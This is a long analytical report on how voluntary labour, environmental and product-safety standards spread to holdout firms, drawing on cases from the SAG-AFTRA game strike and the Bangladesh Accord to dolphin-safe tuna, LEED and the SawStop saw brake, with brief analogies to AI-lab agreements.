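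The count covers both interim agreements like the one in film and cheaper contracts for independent games, which had four tiers by budget, from $250,000 up to $30 million. SAG-AFTRA had introduced the first three tiers in February 2024, five months before the strike, so some developers may have signed to get affordable actors rather than because of the dispute. The union lowered the price for small developers but kept AI protections, the issue in dispute, in all four tiers. This is one way to offer tiers without much dilution.

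The large companies held out for about seven more months after the union announced its 49 signers. They reached a tentative deal in June 2025, and the union suspended the strike on June 11, ten and a half months after it began. Members approved the contract in July with 95% in favor, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), an entertainment law firm. Companies must now get a performer's consent to use a digital replica and disclose how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which prevents companies from using their replicas to generate new material until it ends. Pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with three further raises of 3%, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal*.

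The holdouts accepted much of what the early signers had accepted on AI, but it is less clear that the early signers were the reason. Even a long list of small games doesn't take many customers from the publisher of a hit series, and many games already in development were exempt from the strike, so the large publishers could wait. The film studios had also agreed in 2023 to require actors' consent for digital replicas, so by 2025 it would have been awkward for Disney to refuse its game actors the same principle.

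### Trigger clauses for office cleaners

A film producer who pays actors 11% more can still sell the film if it is good. Office-cleaning contractors are much less able to raise pay on their own. Wages make up most of their costs, and building owners typically choose them by competitive bid and can replace them at short notice. If wages are 80% of a contractor's costs and it alone raises wages by 25%, its costs go up by 20%. It will probably lose its next bid, and its cleaners may lose their jobs.

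The Service Employees International Union faced this problem in its Justice for Janitors campaigns, which began in the mid-1980s. Organizing one contractor at a time could move the work to non-union contractors, so the union used a trigger clause. A contractor that agreed to the union's terms kept paying what its competitors paid until contractors with a stated share of the local market, usually a majority, had also signed. The higher wages then took effect.

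This condition was easier to believe than the six-lab threshold in the earlier example. A contractor would lose business if it paid union wages while most of its rivals did not, so everyone could expect it to wait.

The condition also lets a contractor sign early to please the union while hoping that the market never reaches the threshold. The remaining contractors still need a reason to join, and the union gave them one with strikes and with protests aimed at building owners and their tenants. In Los Angeles in 1990, cleaners in the Century City office district struck against ISS, a large Danish-owned contractor. Police beat marching strikers in June, which drew widespread criticism, and the head of the union's New York local threatened action against ISS in New York. ISS signed soon afterward.

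In Houston in 2006, about 5,300 cleaners won a contract with five large contractors after a strike of about a month. Average pay had been a little over $5 an hour, and the contract raised it in steps to $7.75 by 2009. Because the five settled together, none had to be the first to bid with higher wages. The joint settlement therefore had much the same effect as a trigger.

Leakage was also limited once most of a city's contractors had signed. A building owner could replace a unionized contractor but couldn't move the work abroad, because offices have to be cleaned on site.

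### The Bangladesh Accord and its rival

Clothing brands often move their orders abroad. In 2012 labor groups asked them to sign an agreement on fire and building safety in Bangladesh, where factory fires had killed many garment workers. The agreement's program would start once four brands had signed. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, signed in March, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. Gap had also been negotiating but announced its own program instead, and the agreement remained two signatures short.

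On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed a stronger version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The trigger clause had made joining safer for brands, but it took the disaster and the public anger that followed to get them to sign.

The Accord was a contract between brands and unions. Inspectors examined the factories and published their findings. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs, help ensure that suppliers could afford the work, and stop buying from any that refused. If a brand neglected these duties, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award.

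Many American retailers objected to that last term, and Gap said it would sign if the brands' legal liability were reduced. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and others founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories and required repairs, but it did not give unions the right to enforce its members' promises.

| | Accord, first term | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
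| Unions | Parties to the contract | Not parties |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Who could enforce it | Unions, through binding arbitration | The member companies |
| Repairs completed, by its own count | About 85% by mid-2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The Alliance, the weaker program, reported better repair figures than the Accord, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Each organization counted its own repairs, on different dates and for different sets of factories. The Accord covered more than twice as many factories, and its repair rate passed 90% in the following years. Many factories supplied members of both programs, so the Alliance could count repairs that the Accord's brands had also pushed for.

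The Accord's legal force mattered most when a brand delayed. In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both cases were settled, with one brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million, mostly to fix factories. Nobody outside the Alliance could have brought such a case against one of its members.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used labor surveys to compare Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved more in the garment industry. This is evidence that the response to the disaster helped as a whole, but the response included both programs and a higher minimum wage, so the comparison can't show which program worked better.

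*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) reports the best experiment, which covered 84 factories that supplied the Alliance's members. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many didn't comply properly. The Alliance began enforcing the rule in a randomly chosen group of the factories before the others. Compliance rose in that group and safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity. So even the Alliance, which had weaker legal force than the Accord, could change its suppliers' behavior when it used its members' orders to enforce a specific rule. The experiment didn't test whether the Accord would have achieved more.

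The safety programs may also have left Bangladesh with fewer garment factories and jobs than it would otherwise have had, as Grier, Mahmood and Powell estimated in *Anti-Sweatshop Activism and the Safety-Employment Tradeoff* (2023). Such estimates depend heavily on how well other countries approximate Bangladesh without the programs. But some loss is plausible, because small factories were the least able to pay for sprinklers and stronger columns.

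The companies that refused the Accord never signed it, but within two months they had set up a program that copied much of it, including public inspection results and the loss of orders for suppliers that wouldn't make repairs. The Rana Plaza collapse would have pushed them to do something anyway, but a binding agreement signed by their competitors probably raised the minimum they could get away with. It did not get them to accept binding arbitration, and Walmart and Gap stayed out when brands and unions replaced the Accord with a new international agreement in 2021.

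### Tomato buyers and the Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers wanted higher standards for farmworkers in Florida's tomato fields. It had little power over the growers who employed its members, so it turned to the growers' customers. It began a boycott of Taco Bell in 2001, and four years later the restaurant chain's owner agreed to pay an extra penny per pound of tomatoes for the pickers. McDonald's signed a similar agreement in 2007, and Burger King did in 2008.

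The growers' trade association, the Florida Tomato Growers Exchange, then moved against the early adopters by threatening a $100,000 fine for any member that took part. Growers stopped passing on the extra money, and buyers paid it into an escrow account instead. The impasse ended in the autumn of 2010, when two of the largest growers broke with the Exchange and signed. The Exchange gave way a few weeks later, which brought in about 90% of the state's tomato industry. The two growers were apparently what Heal and Kunreuther call a tipping set.

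Under the resulting Fair Food Program, participating buyers pay the premium and promise to buy Florida tomatoes only from growers in good standing. Workers can report abuses to a hotline at any hour, and an independent monitor investigates complaints and audits the farms. A grower with violations normally gets a chance to correct them. If it fails to, or if the monitor finds forced labor, the monitor suspends it, and participating buyers have to stop buying from it. Walmart joined in 2014, which greatly increased the sales a grower would lose if suspended.

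Most of the evidence on the program's results comes from its own monitor, and there is no experiment like the one in Bangladesh. But prosecutors had brought a series of forced-labor cases on Florida farms in the years before the program, and observers who knew the fields well reported large improvements after it. Growers also have a clear incentive to comply, since a fresh-tomato grower that loses its main customers during harvest has only days to find others.

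Several large buyers refused to join. The supermarket chain Publix said that wages were a matter between growers and their workers, and that growers could include any raise in the price of their tomatoes. Because most Florida growers had joined, Publix could buy tomatoes picked under the program's rules without paying the premium. The hamburger chain Wendy's stopped buying Florida tomatoes and bought from Mexico, where the program did not operate. Years of boycotts and marches didn't persuade either company to sign. Nearly all the growers had joined because buyers could stop buying from them, but the program could threaten the remaining buyers only with bad publicity.

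In all these campaigns, someone could withhold labor or orders. Actors and cleaners could refuse to work, and brands and restaurants could stop buying. How much this moved the holdouts depended on how easily they could do without what was withheld. Office owners needed cleaners in their buildings every night, and tomato growers needed buyers within days. The game publishers had other games to finish and held out for most of a year, while Wendy's found tomatoes elsewhere and never signed.

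## Do environmental labels pull in the firms that refuse them?

The Fair Food Program had power over tomato growers because a few large buyers could stop ordering. Environmental labels are meant to have a similar effect through buyers who may number in the millions and never see how a product was made.

A label is a club good, since only firms that pass an assessor's check may put the mark on their products. It can earn them a higher price or a contract they would otherwise have lost. Campaigners may also target holdouts instead of them.

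Polls in which people say they would pay more for a cleaner product are weak evidence of what they do in a shop. In *Buying Green*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) ran experiments in 419 Gap stores and 155 of the company's outlet stores. Labels about a program to reduce water pollution from laundering denim substantially raised sales among female shoppers. But a label that sways only some customers may not worry a rival much.

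### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim with dolphins. From around 1960, tuna crews looked for dolphins at the surface, herded them with speedboats and closed a net around the dolphins and tuna together. Many dolphins got tangled in the nets and drowned. Deaths peaked at an estimated 550,000 in 1961, according to *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021).

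American law and better nets reduced the number of dolphins that American boats killed. But stricter rules in 1981 also led many owners to register their boats in other countries or fish elsewhere, and foreign boats took their place. Congress responded to this leakage in 1984 and 1988 by requiring countries that sold tuna in the United States to bring their dolphin deaths down to a level comparable with the American fleet's.

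Environmental groups had boycotted canned tuna since the early 1970s, but the canners kept buying tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins. Then a biologist, Samuel LaBudde, worked undercover on a Panamanian boat and filmed dolphins dying in its nets. The film first aired in March 1988. StarKist, the largest canner, began to take customers' complaints seriously later that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990). Over lunch in December 1989, the record executive Jerry Moss told Anthony O'Reilly, the head of StarKist's parent company, Heinz, that people wanted the dolphins left alone and would pay the extra cost.

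On April 12, 1990, StarKist, which had 35% of the American market, announced that it would stop buying tuna caught in association with dolphins. Bumble Bee made the same promise a few hours later, and the owner of Chicken of the Sea joined them, according to Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy*. The Los Angeles Times' *Please Pass the ‘Dolphin Safe’ Tuna* reported that the three companies sold 70% of the country's tuna.

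Once the market leader's cans were labeled "dolphin safe," shoppers would have wondered about its two rivals' cans. A Senate bill sponsored by Joe Biden would also have forced canners to label tuna from nets that ensnared dolphins. Switching was cheap. O'Reilly expected it to add a couple of cents or more to the price of a can, and yellowfin made up only a quarter of the American tuna catch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for the Dolphins*, so the canners could buy other tuna. Much of the cost fell on American boat owners, whose association called the decision "devastating."

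Later that year, Congress passed a law defining the label. A canner could call its tuna dolphin-safe only if the boat had not set a net on dolphins at any point on the trip, and an observer on board had to confirm this. The law exempted boats too small to fish this way. It came after the canners' promise, but it stopped competitors from using the same words for a weaker promise.

Even so, people argued about compliance almost at once. By December 1990 Bumble Bee was defending itself in advertisements against a boycott proposed by Earth Island Institute, the group that had supported LaBudde, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Dolphin-Safe’ Claims Remain Cause for Debate* reported. Three decades later, all three brands were facing claims that they misled shoppers, according to Ebersole (2021), in *How ‘dolphin safe’ is canned tuna, really?*

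The label increased tuna sales only slightly. Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, used checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets to compare spending on canned tuna with spending on luncheon meat and other canned meat and seafood. LaBudde's film reduced tuna's share of this spending. The label gradually raised that share, but by December 1995 it was only about 1% higher than it would have been otherwise. Virtually all canned tuna was dolphin-safe by then, so the label gave no canner an advantage over other brands, and each canner probably benefited mainly by not being the only one without it.

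The change at sea was much larger. These figures come from the *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) by the IATTC, the international commission that manages the fishery.

| Year | Dolphins killed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 132,169 | Highest figure since at least 1979 |
| 1989 | 98,451 | Last full year before the canners' promise |
| 1990 | 53,874 | Canners' promise and labeling law |
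| 1991 | 27,127 | U.S. embargo on Mexican tuna |
| 1992 | 15,539 | Fishing countries agree on a limit for each boat |
| 1993 | 3,601 | First full year after that agreement |
| 2024 | 859 | Observers on every trip by a large boat |

Boats still set their nets around dolphins 10,554 times in 2024, but no dolphin died in 96% of those sets. Under the 1992 agreement, each boat gets a yearly limit on dolphin deaths, which averaged 41 in 2024, and must stop setting nets around dolphins once it reaches that limit. Ballance and colleagues attribute the agreement to the foreign fleets' desire to get back into the American market.

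These fleets are holdouts that changed their conduct without joining. They killed over 99% fewer dolphins in 2024 than in 1986, but they still can't use the American label, because it rules out their fishing method whether or not any dolphins die. The label did not cause the whole decline, since embargoes also kept much of the same tuna out of the same market, and deaths had begun to fall before 1990. How far the dolphin populations have recovered is unclear, because the latest estimates of their size are from 2006.

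Some of the excluded tuna went elsewhere. An Earth Island campaigner told the Los Angeles Times in December 1990 that Italian canneries were buying it cheaply. In 2001 the countries in the agreement created a rival dolphin-safe label for tuna from sets in which the observer saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured. The United States does not allow that label on its market. Earth Island Institute reports in *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna* that more than 90% of the world's tuna industry has adopted its stricter standard, and names companies in Mexico, Colombia and Venezuela as the main holdouts.

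### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company that cleaned up alone would have received little credit. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made a joint program, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

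Members agreed to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how much to cut. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could embarrass slow members at meetings but had never expelled one for falling short, partly because antitrust rules limit how competitors can punish one another.

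King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the program with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions reported by factories. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for lasting differences between facilities, but they found no sign that membership helped.

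The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program put pressure on holdouts but also protected members that were not working to improve.

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading, because companies that join may be those that find it hardest to reduce their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the program then costs Dow less, but the pressure shouldn't directly affect emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

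Using this method on data from 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel between three and four years of that decline. The method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no reduction on average, and some of its tests showed increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much pollution increased.

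The effect may be different for safety. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership reduced accidents. A company suffers heavy losses when its own plant explodes, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbors.

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would certify its members, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. King and Lenox's findings helped bring about the reform, according to King's article in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* But the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not how much it emits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' plants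 with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on emissions in its preliminary results.

By 2002 government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The holdouts had to do much of what the members had promised, whether or not they cared about the program's reputation.

King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants. Twice, the institute showed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it to shut down. No regulator backed the chemical association's codes in this way.

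### Forest certification and the producers' answer

Timber producers faced a standard they did not control. Environmental groups, community organizations and some timber buyers founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The FSC gives its environmental, social and business members equal voting power, so timber companies can't outvote the other two groups. Independent auditors inspect the forests, and separate certificates track the wood through sawmills and factories to the shop.

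Many producers refused to join the FSC, but they could not ignore it once large retailers started asking for certified wood, so they wrote their own standards. The American Forest & Paper Association adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 and, like the chemical association, required its members to take part. In 1999 European forest owners founded what is now PEFC, which endorses national schemes. Many of these owners were families with small holdings, for whom an FSC audit was expensive per hectare. PEFC endorsed SFI in 2005. PEFC-endorsed schemes now cover well over 250 million hectares and the FSC covers about 160 million, with some forests certified under both.

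The rival programs' procedures became more alike. SFI started with companies reporting on themselves, then added independent audits and a board separate from the trade association. The FSC diluted its standard somewhat. It had too little certified wood to supply stores, so it let manufacturers label products that mixed certified wood with wood that had passed only basic checks. The programs' logging rules still differ. SFI allows clear-cuts averaging up to 120 acres, while the FSC's rules for the American Pacific coast set a much lower limit. As with the Alliance in Bangladesh, the firms that refused the stricter program ended up copying part of it.

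Studies of deforestation give mixed results:

- **Indonesia:** Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared certified logging areas with similar uncertified ones. They estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008.
- **Mexico:** Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tracked forests before and after FSC certification and could not detect any effect.
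- **Chile:** Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of Nonstate, Market-Driven Governance on Chilean Forests*, studied the FSC, an industry-backed rival and an agreement between timber companies and campaigners. Deforestation fell by 2% to 23% on participating properties, depending on the program.

Timber certification can have only a limited effect on deforestation, because farmers and ranchers do much of the clearing in the tropics. They want the land and have no use for a timber label. A logging company that plans to harvest the same forest again in thirty years already has a reason to keep the land forested, so the companies most willing to seek certification may be those with the least to change.

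### LEED and the effect of tiers

In the six-lab example, a less demanding basic tier made joining easier but tempted labs at the full standard to drop down to it. A visible next level can lead firms to move up if their customers ask for it.

LEED, a building rating system run by the nonprofit U.S. Green Building Council, has four levels. In the 2009 version, a building needed 40 points for the basic certificate, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum. Developers earn points for features such as efficient heating, water-saving fixtures and access to public transport.

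Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) found in *Performance or Marketing Benefits? The Case of LEED Certification* that buildings' LEED scores cluster just above each threshold. Developers seem to add features to reach the next level and then stop. A project heading for 57 points has a good reason to find three more, but one that has reached 62 gets no higher grade until it reaches 80. The tiers therefore pull some buildings above the basic certificate. The placement of the thresholds matters because a wide gap between two levels leaves many projects with no reason to improve.

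*Do LEED-Certified Buildings Save Energy? Yes, But…* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) examined energy use in 100 certified buildings. On average they used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area than comparable conventional buildings, but roughly a third used more than their conventional counterparts. A building's grade had little connection with its measured energy use. One reason is that developers can earn points for features unrelated to energy. Another is that engineers predict a building's energy use before anyone moves in, and the occupants may use more.

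Neither study shows whether a developer that starts with a basic certificate aims higher on its next building. A coalition would want to know this before offering a reluctant firm an easy first tier. Much also depends on what customers ask for. If a city requires Silver for its own buildings, for instance, a basic certificate is useless to anyone bidding for that work.

For years, LEED's credit for certified wood went only to FSC wood, which gave timber companies outside the FSC a reason to support a competing building label, Green Globes. In 2016, LEED began a trial that let wood from other certification schemes, including SFI, earn the credit.

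### Why tuna companies followed and others did not

StarKist's announcement put pressure on two competitors, and once they followed, shoppers had few other cans to choose from. No single timber company could have that effect, because millions of families and firms own forests in the United States alone, so the FSC's supporters concentrated on big retail chains. But signing up most of an industry is not enough. Members of the chemical association produced more than half of the industry's output, yet Responsible Care gave their customers no way to tell a clean member from a dirty one.

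An observer on a tuna boat can see whether the crew sets a net on dolphins and count how many die. Outsiders also had good public data on chemical emissions. But Responsible Care set no limit on emissions, so nobody could use the data to show that a member had broken its promise. A certificate for an AI lab would have the same weakness if it only required the lab to have a process for managing risk.

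Producers who disliked the FSC could put another forest label on their wood, and few shoppers were likely to know the difference. Tuna fleets that objected to the American standard also had their own label from 2001, but American law kept it out of the United States, the market they most wanted.

Mexican boats were 43 of the 97 that used their dolphin limits in 2024, according to IATTC's *Report of the meeting* (2025). Mexico challenged the American label at the World Trade Organization in 2008, arguing that the United States imposed stricter conditions on tuna from the eastern Pacific than on tuna from other oceans. The WTO ruled for Mexico in 2012 and in 2017 authorized it to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions. The United States kept the ban on setting nets on dolphins and tightened the rules for tuna caught elsewhere until the WTO accepted the label. Mexican boats that set nets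 on dolphins still can't use the label, but Mexico's complaint led to stricter checks on boats in other oceans.

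## How did product-safety standards spread through industries that resisted them?

Most toolmakers never adopted a saw that stops when it touches a finger, while carmakers put automatic brakes in nearly every new car within eight years of promising to. Both features protect the user, so they should be easier to sell than dolphin-safe tuna, which shoppers choose for the dolphins' sake. In Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013), the saw's inventor recalled that when he showed it to toolmakers around 2000, an executive told him "safety doesn't sell."

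### Twenty carmakers and a published score

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with about 99% of the American market promised to make it standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the system standard three years sooner than a regulation would.

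Each company promised to put automatic brakes in at least 95% of the light vehicles it built for the United States in the year beginning September 2022. The performance requirement was low. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), a system passed if it reduced the car's speed by at least 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car could pass by hitting the obstacle at 15 mph instead of 25. Companies vouched for their own systems and reported their own figures, which IIHS published every year with the companies' names.

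IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten companies had equipped at least 95% of their vehicles with the technology by August 2020, four of them a year earlier, while five others still equipped fewer than half. Fifteen companies had reached 95% by August 2022, just before the target year began. All twenty had reached it by the end of the target year, including the five that were furthest behind in 2021.

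| Company | Vehicles with the brakes, 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | 43% | 96% | 96% (figure from 2022) |
| General Motors | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Maserati | 72% | 71% | 96% |

It is hard to say how much of this came from embarrassment, because carmakers usually add equipment when they redesign a model, and some of these jumps would have happened anyway. But the figures for heavy pickups and vans suggest that companies aimed at the published target. These vehicles had a later deadline and counted only toward a company's overall percentage. In 2023 General Motors had the brakes in 98% of its lighter vehicles and 6% of its heavier ones, and that combined share already met the later target.

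Companies could also stop reporting once they reached 95%. Honda kept reporting, and IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) shows that its figure fell from 96% to 93% because of supply problems. BMW and Tesla sent no figures that year, so the public couldn't tell whether theirs had fallen too.

IIHS also gives safety awards to individual models, and carmakers advertise the awards. For several years a model could win with automatic braking as an optional extra, so the awards encouraged companies to develop the system, while the pledge got it into cheaper cars. By 2022 most systems earned the top rating in the original test. IIHS dropped that test from its award criteria and added one for detecting pedestrians at night, so companies had to improve their systems to keep winning.

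The government's five-star ratings have been harder to tighten. NHTSA delayed tougher criteria by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published a test procedure, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

IIHS research found that collision warnings combined with automatic brakes cut rear-end crashes by half. IIHS used this finding to predict that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The prediction also depends on a guess about how fast the brakes would have spread without the pledge. The companies that met the pledge years early might have done so anyway, so it probably mattered most for the slow ones.

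The braking pledge achieved more than Barrett's models would predict for an agreement that nearly all carmakers joined, probably because much of the benefit goes to the car's buyer. A carmaker could charge for that benefit whether or not its rivals complied.

### Why the same carmakers fought the federal rule

Consumer advocates asked NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016, two months before the pledge. A year later the agency refused, partly because of the pledge. This is some evidence that a voluntary program can delay a law.

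Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the rule required far more than the pledge. From September 2029, new cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

Toyota and Volkswagen had both met the pledge early. They and the industry's trade group still asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA changed little in the rule, and in January 2025 the trade group sued, calling it "practically impossible with available technology," as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The court put the case on hold while the new administration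 reviewed the rule.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says model-year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But brakes that satisfy the pledge can fall well short of the rule.

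If the new deadline holds, the rule will take effect fifteen years after the pledge. Keeping the pledge may have given these companies less reason to oppose a law that required only what they were already doing, but it did not lead them to support a stricter one.

### The saw brake that rivals refused

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, worked out how to stop a table saw's blade before it could take off a finger. His device runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the body absorbs part of the signal, and a spring jams an aluminum wedge between the teeth. The blade stops in about three thousandths of a second, and the user usually gets only a minor cut.

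Gass and three colleagues founded a company, SawStop, and tried to license the device to the big toolmakers. Ryobi came closest to a deal, sending a signed agreement in January 2002 with a royalty of 3% of a saw's wholesale price, rising to as much as 8% if the industry adopted the technology widely. Gass says he sent it back to have a typing error fixed and never saw it again. Ryobi's former general counsel testified that SawStop was asking too much. This kind of royalty also discourages a coalition, because the technology gets more expensive as more companies adopt it.

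The toolmakers were also worried about lawsuits. For decades they had told juries that everyone knows a saw is dangerous. That defense would weaken once a company sold a saw that didn't cut off fingers. David Peot, a former Ryobi executive, testified to a feeling in the industry that if one company made such an improvement, the others could be at a disadvantage. Bosch warned of "a new and significant liability concern" in an April 2002 memo. Each company was safer in court if none adopted the device.

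SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, and people hurt by other companies' saws sued the manufacturers. Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer, won $1.5 million from Ryobi in 2010, although he had been working without the blade guard. Ryobi won a similar case in Chicago. By 2013, about 150 such lawsuits had been filed, and roughly 70 had been settled.

The price of a saw brake is small compared with the harm table saws cause. In 2011 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, estimated that table-saw injuries cost society $2.36 billion a year, including pain and lost wages. Americans were buying about 500,000 table saws a year, so the injuries cost about $4,700 for each saw sold. A brake could add $285 to $700 to the price of the cheapest type of saw, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Toolmakers call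 the injury estimate greatly exaggerated, but the brake would still cost less than the injuries unless the estimate were several times too high.

A toolmaker that had to pay for those injuries would have had a strong reason to install the brake. Gerald Wheeler, who ran a wood shop in Arkansas, bought two of the first SawStop saws after two of his employees were maimed and he faced $95,000 in medical bills and a doubling of his workers' compensation rates. A hobbyist who has never had an accident is more likely to notice that SawStop's cheapest model costs $900, while other saws start at less than $150.

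### Who controlled the saw standard

Table saws already had a voluntary safety standard. A technical committee dominated by the industry developed it with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organization. The standard called for a hood over the blade, which many users removed because it got in the way. In 2007 a revision introduced a better guard, which became a requirement in 2010.

By law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must rely on a voluntary standard if it adequately reduces the risk and companies generally follow it. The toolmakers argued that the agency first had to find out whether the new table-saw guard worked. Emergency rooms treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend, although most saws in use had the new guard by 2021. In a CPSC study of 2017 injuries, the old guard appeared to be seven times as risky. But injuries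 should have fallen if the new guard were that much safer, so the agency gave more weight to the trend.

In 2015 and 2016 UL balloted proposals to add a saw brake to the standard. CPSC's staff supported them, but both ballots failed.

SawStop sued the toolmakers for conspiring to keep its device off the market. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015), the Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected the claim that they had manipulated the standard. In *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), it ended the rest of the case because SawStop had sued too late, without deciding whether the companies had organized a boycott.

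SawStop also used its patents to block a company that tried to follow it. Bosch brought out a saw that pulled the blade below the table without damaging the blade. SawStop complained of infringement, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the saw. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back to the American market. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

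CPSC had been considering a table saw safety rule since SawStop petitioned for one in 2003. It proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023, estimating net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. In *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, Commissioner Feldman (2023) pointed out that Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology and that nobody had promised to license them on fair terms. In February 2024 SawStop offered to share one key patent if the rule passed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

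CPSC withdrew the rule despite the offer. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the withdrawal effective September 29, 2025, so any future rule will need a new proposal. Under Feldman, by then its acting chairman, CPSC said it had prevented a monopoly. That argument was partly right, because a company making $150 saws might still have needed SawStop's patents. The rule limited how deeply a saw could cut a test finger and let companies choose the method, but Felder's saw, which already used a different system, costs over $25,000.

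### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

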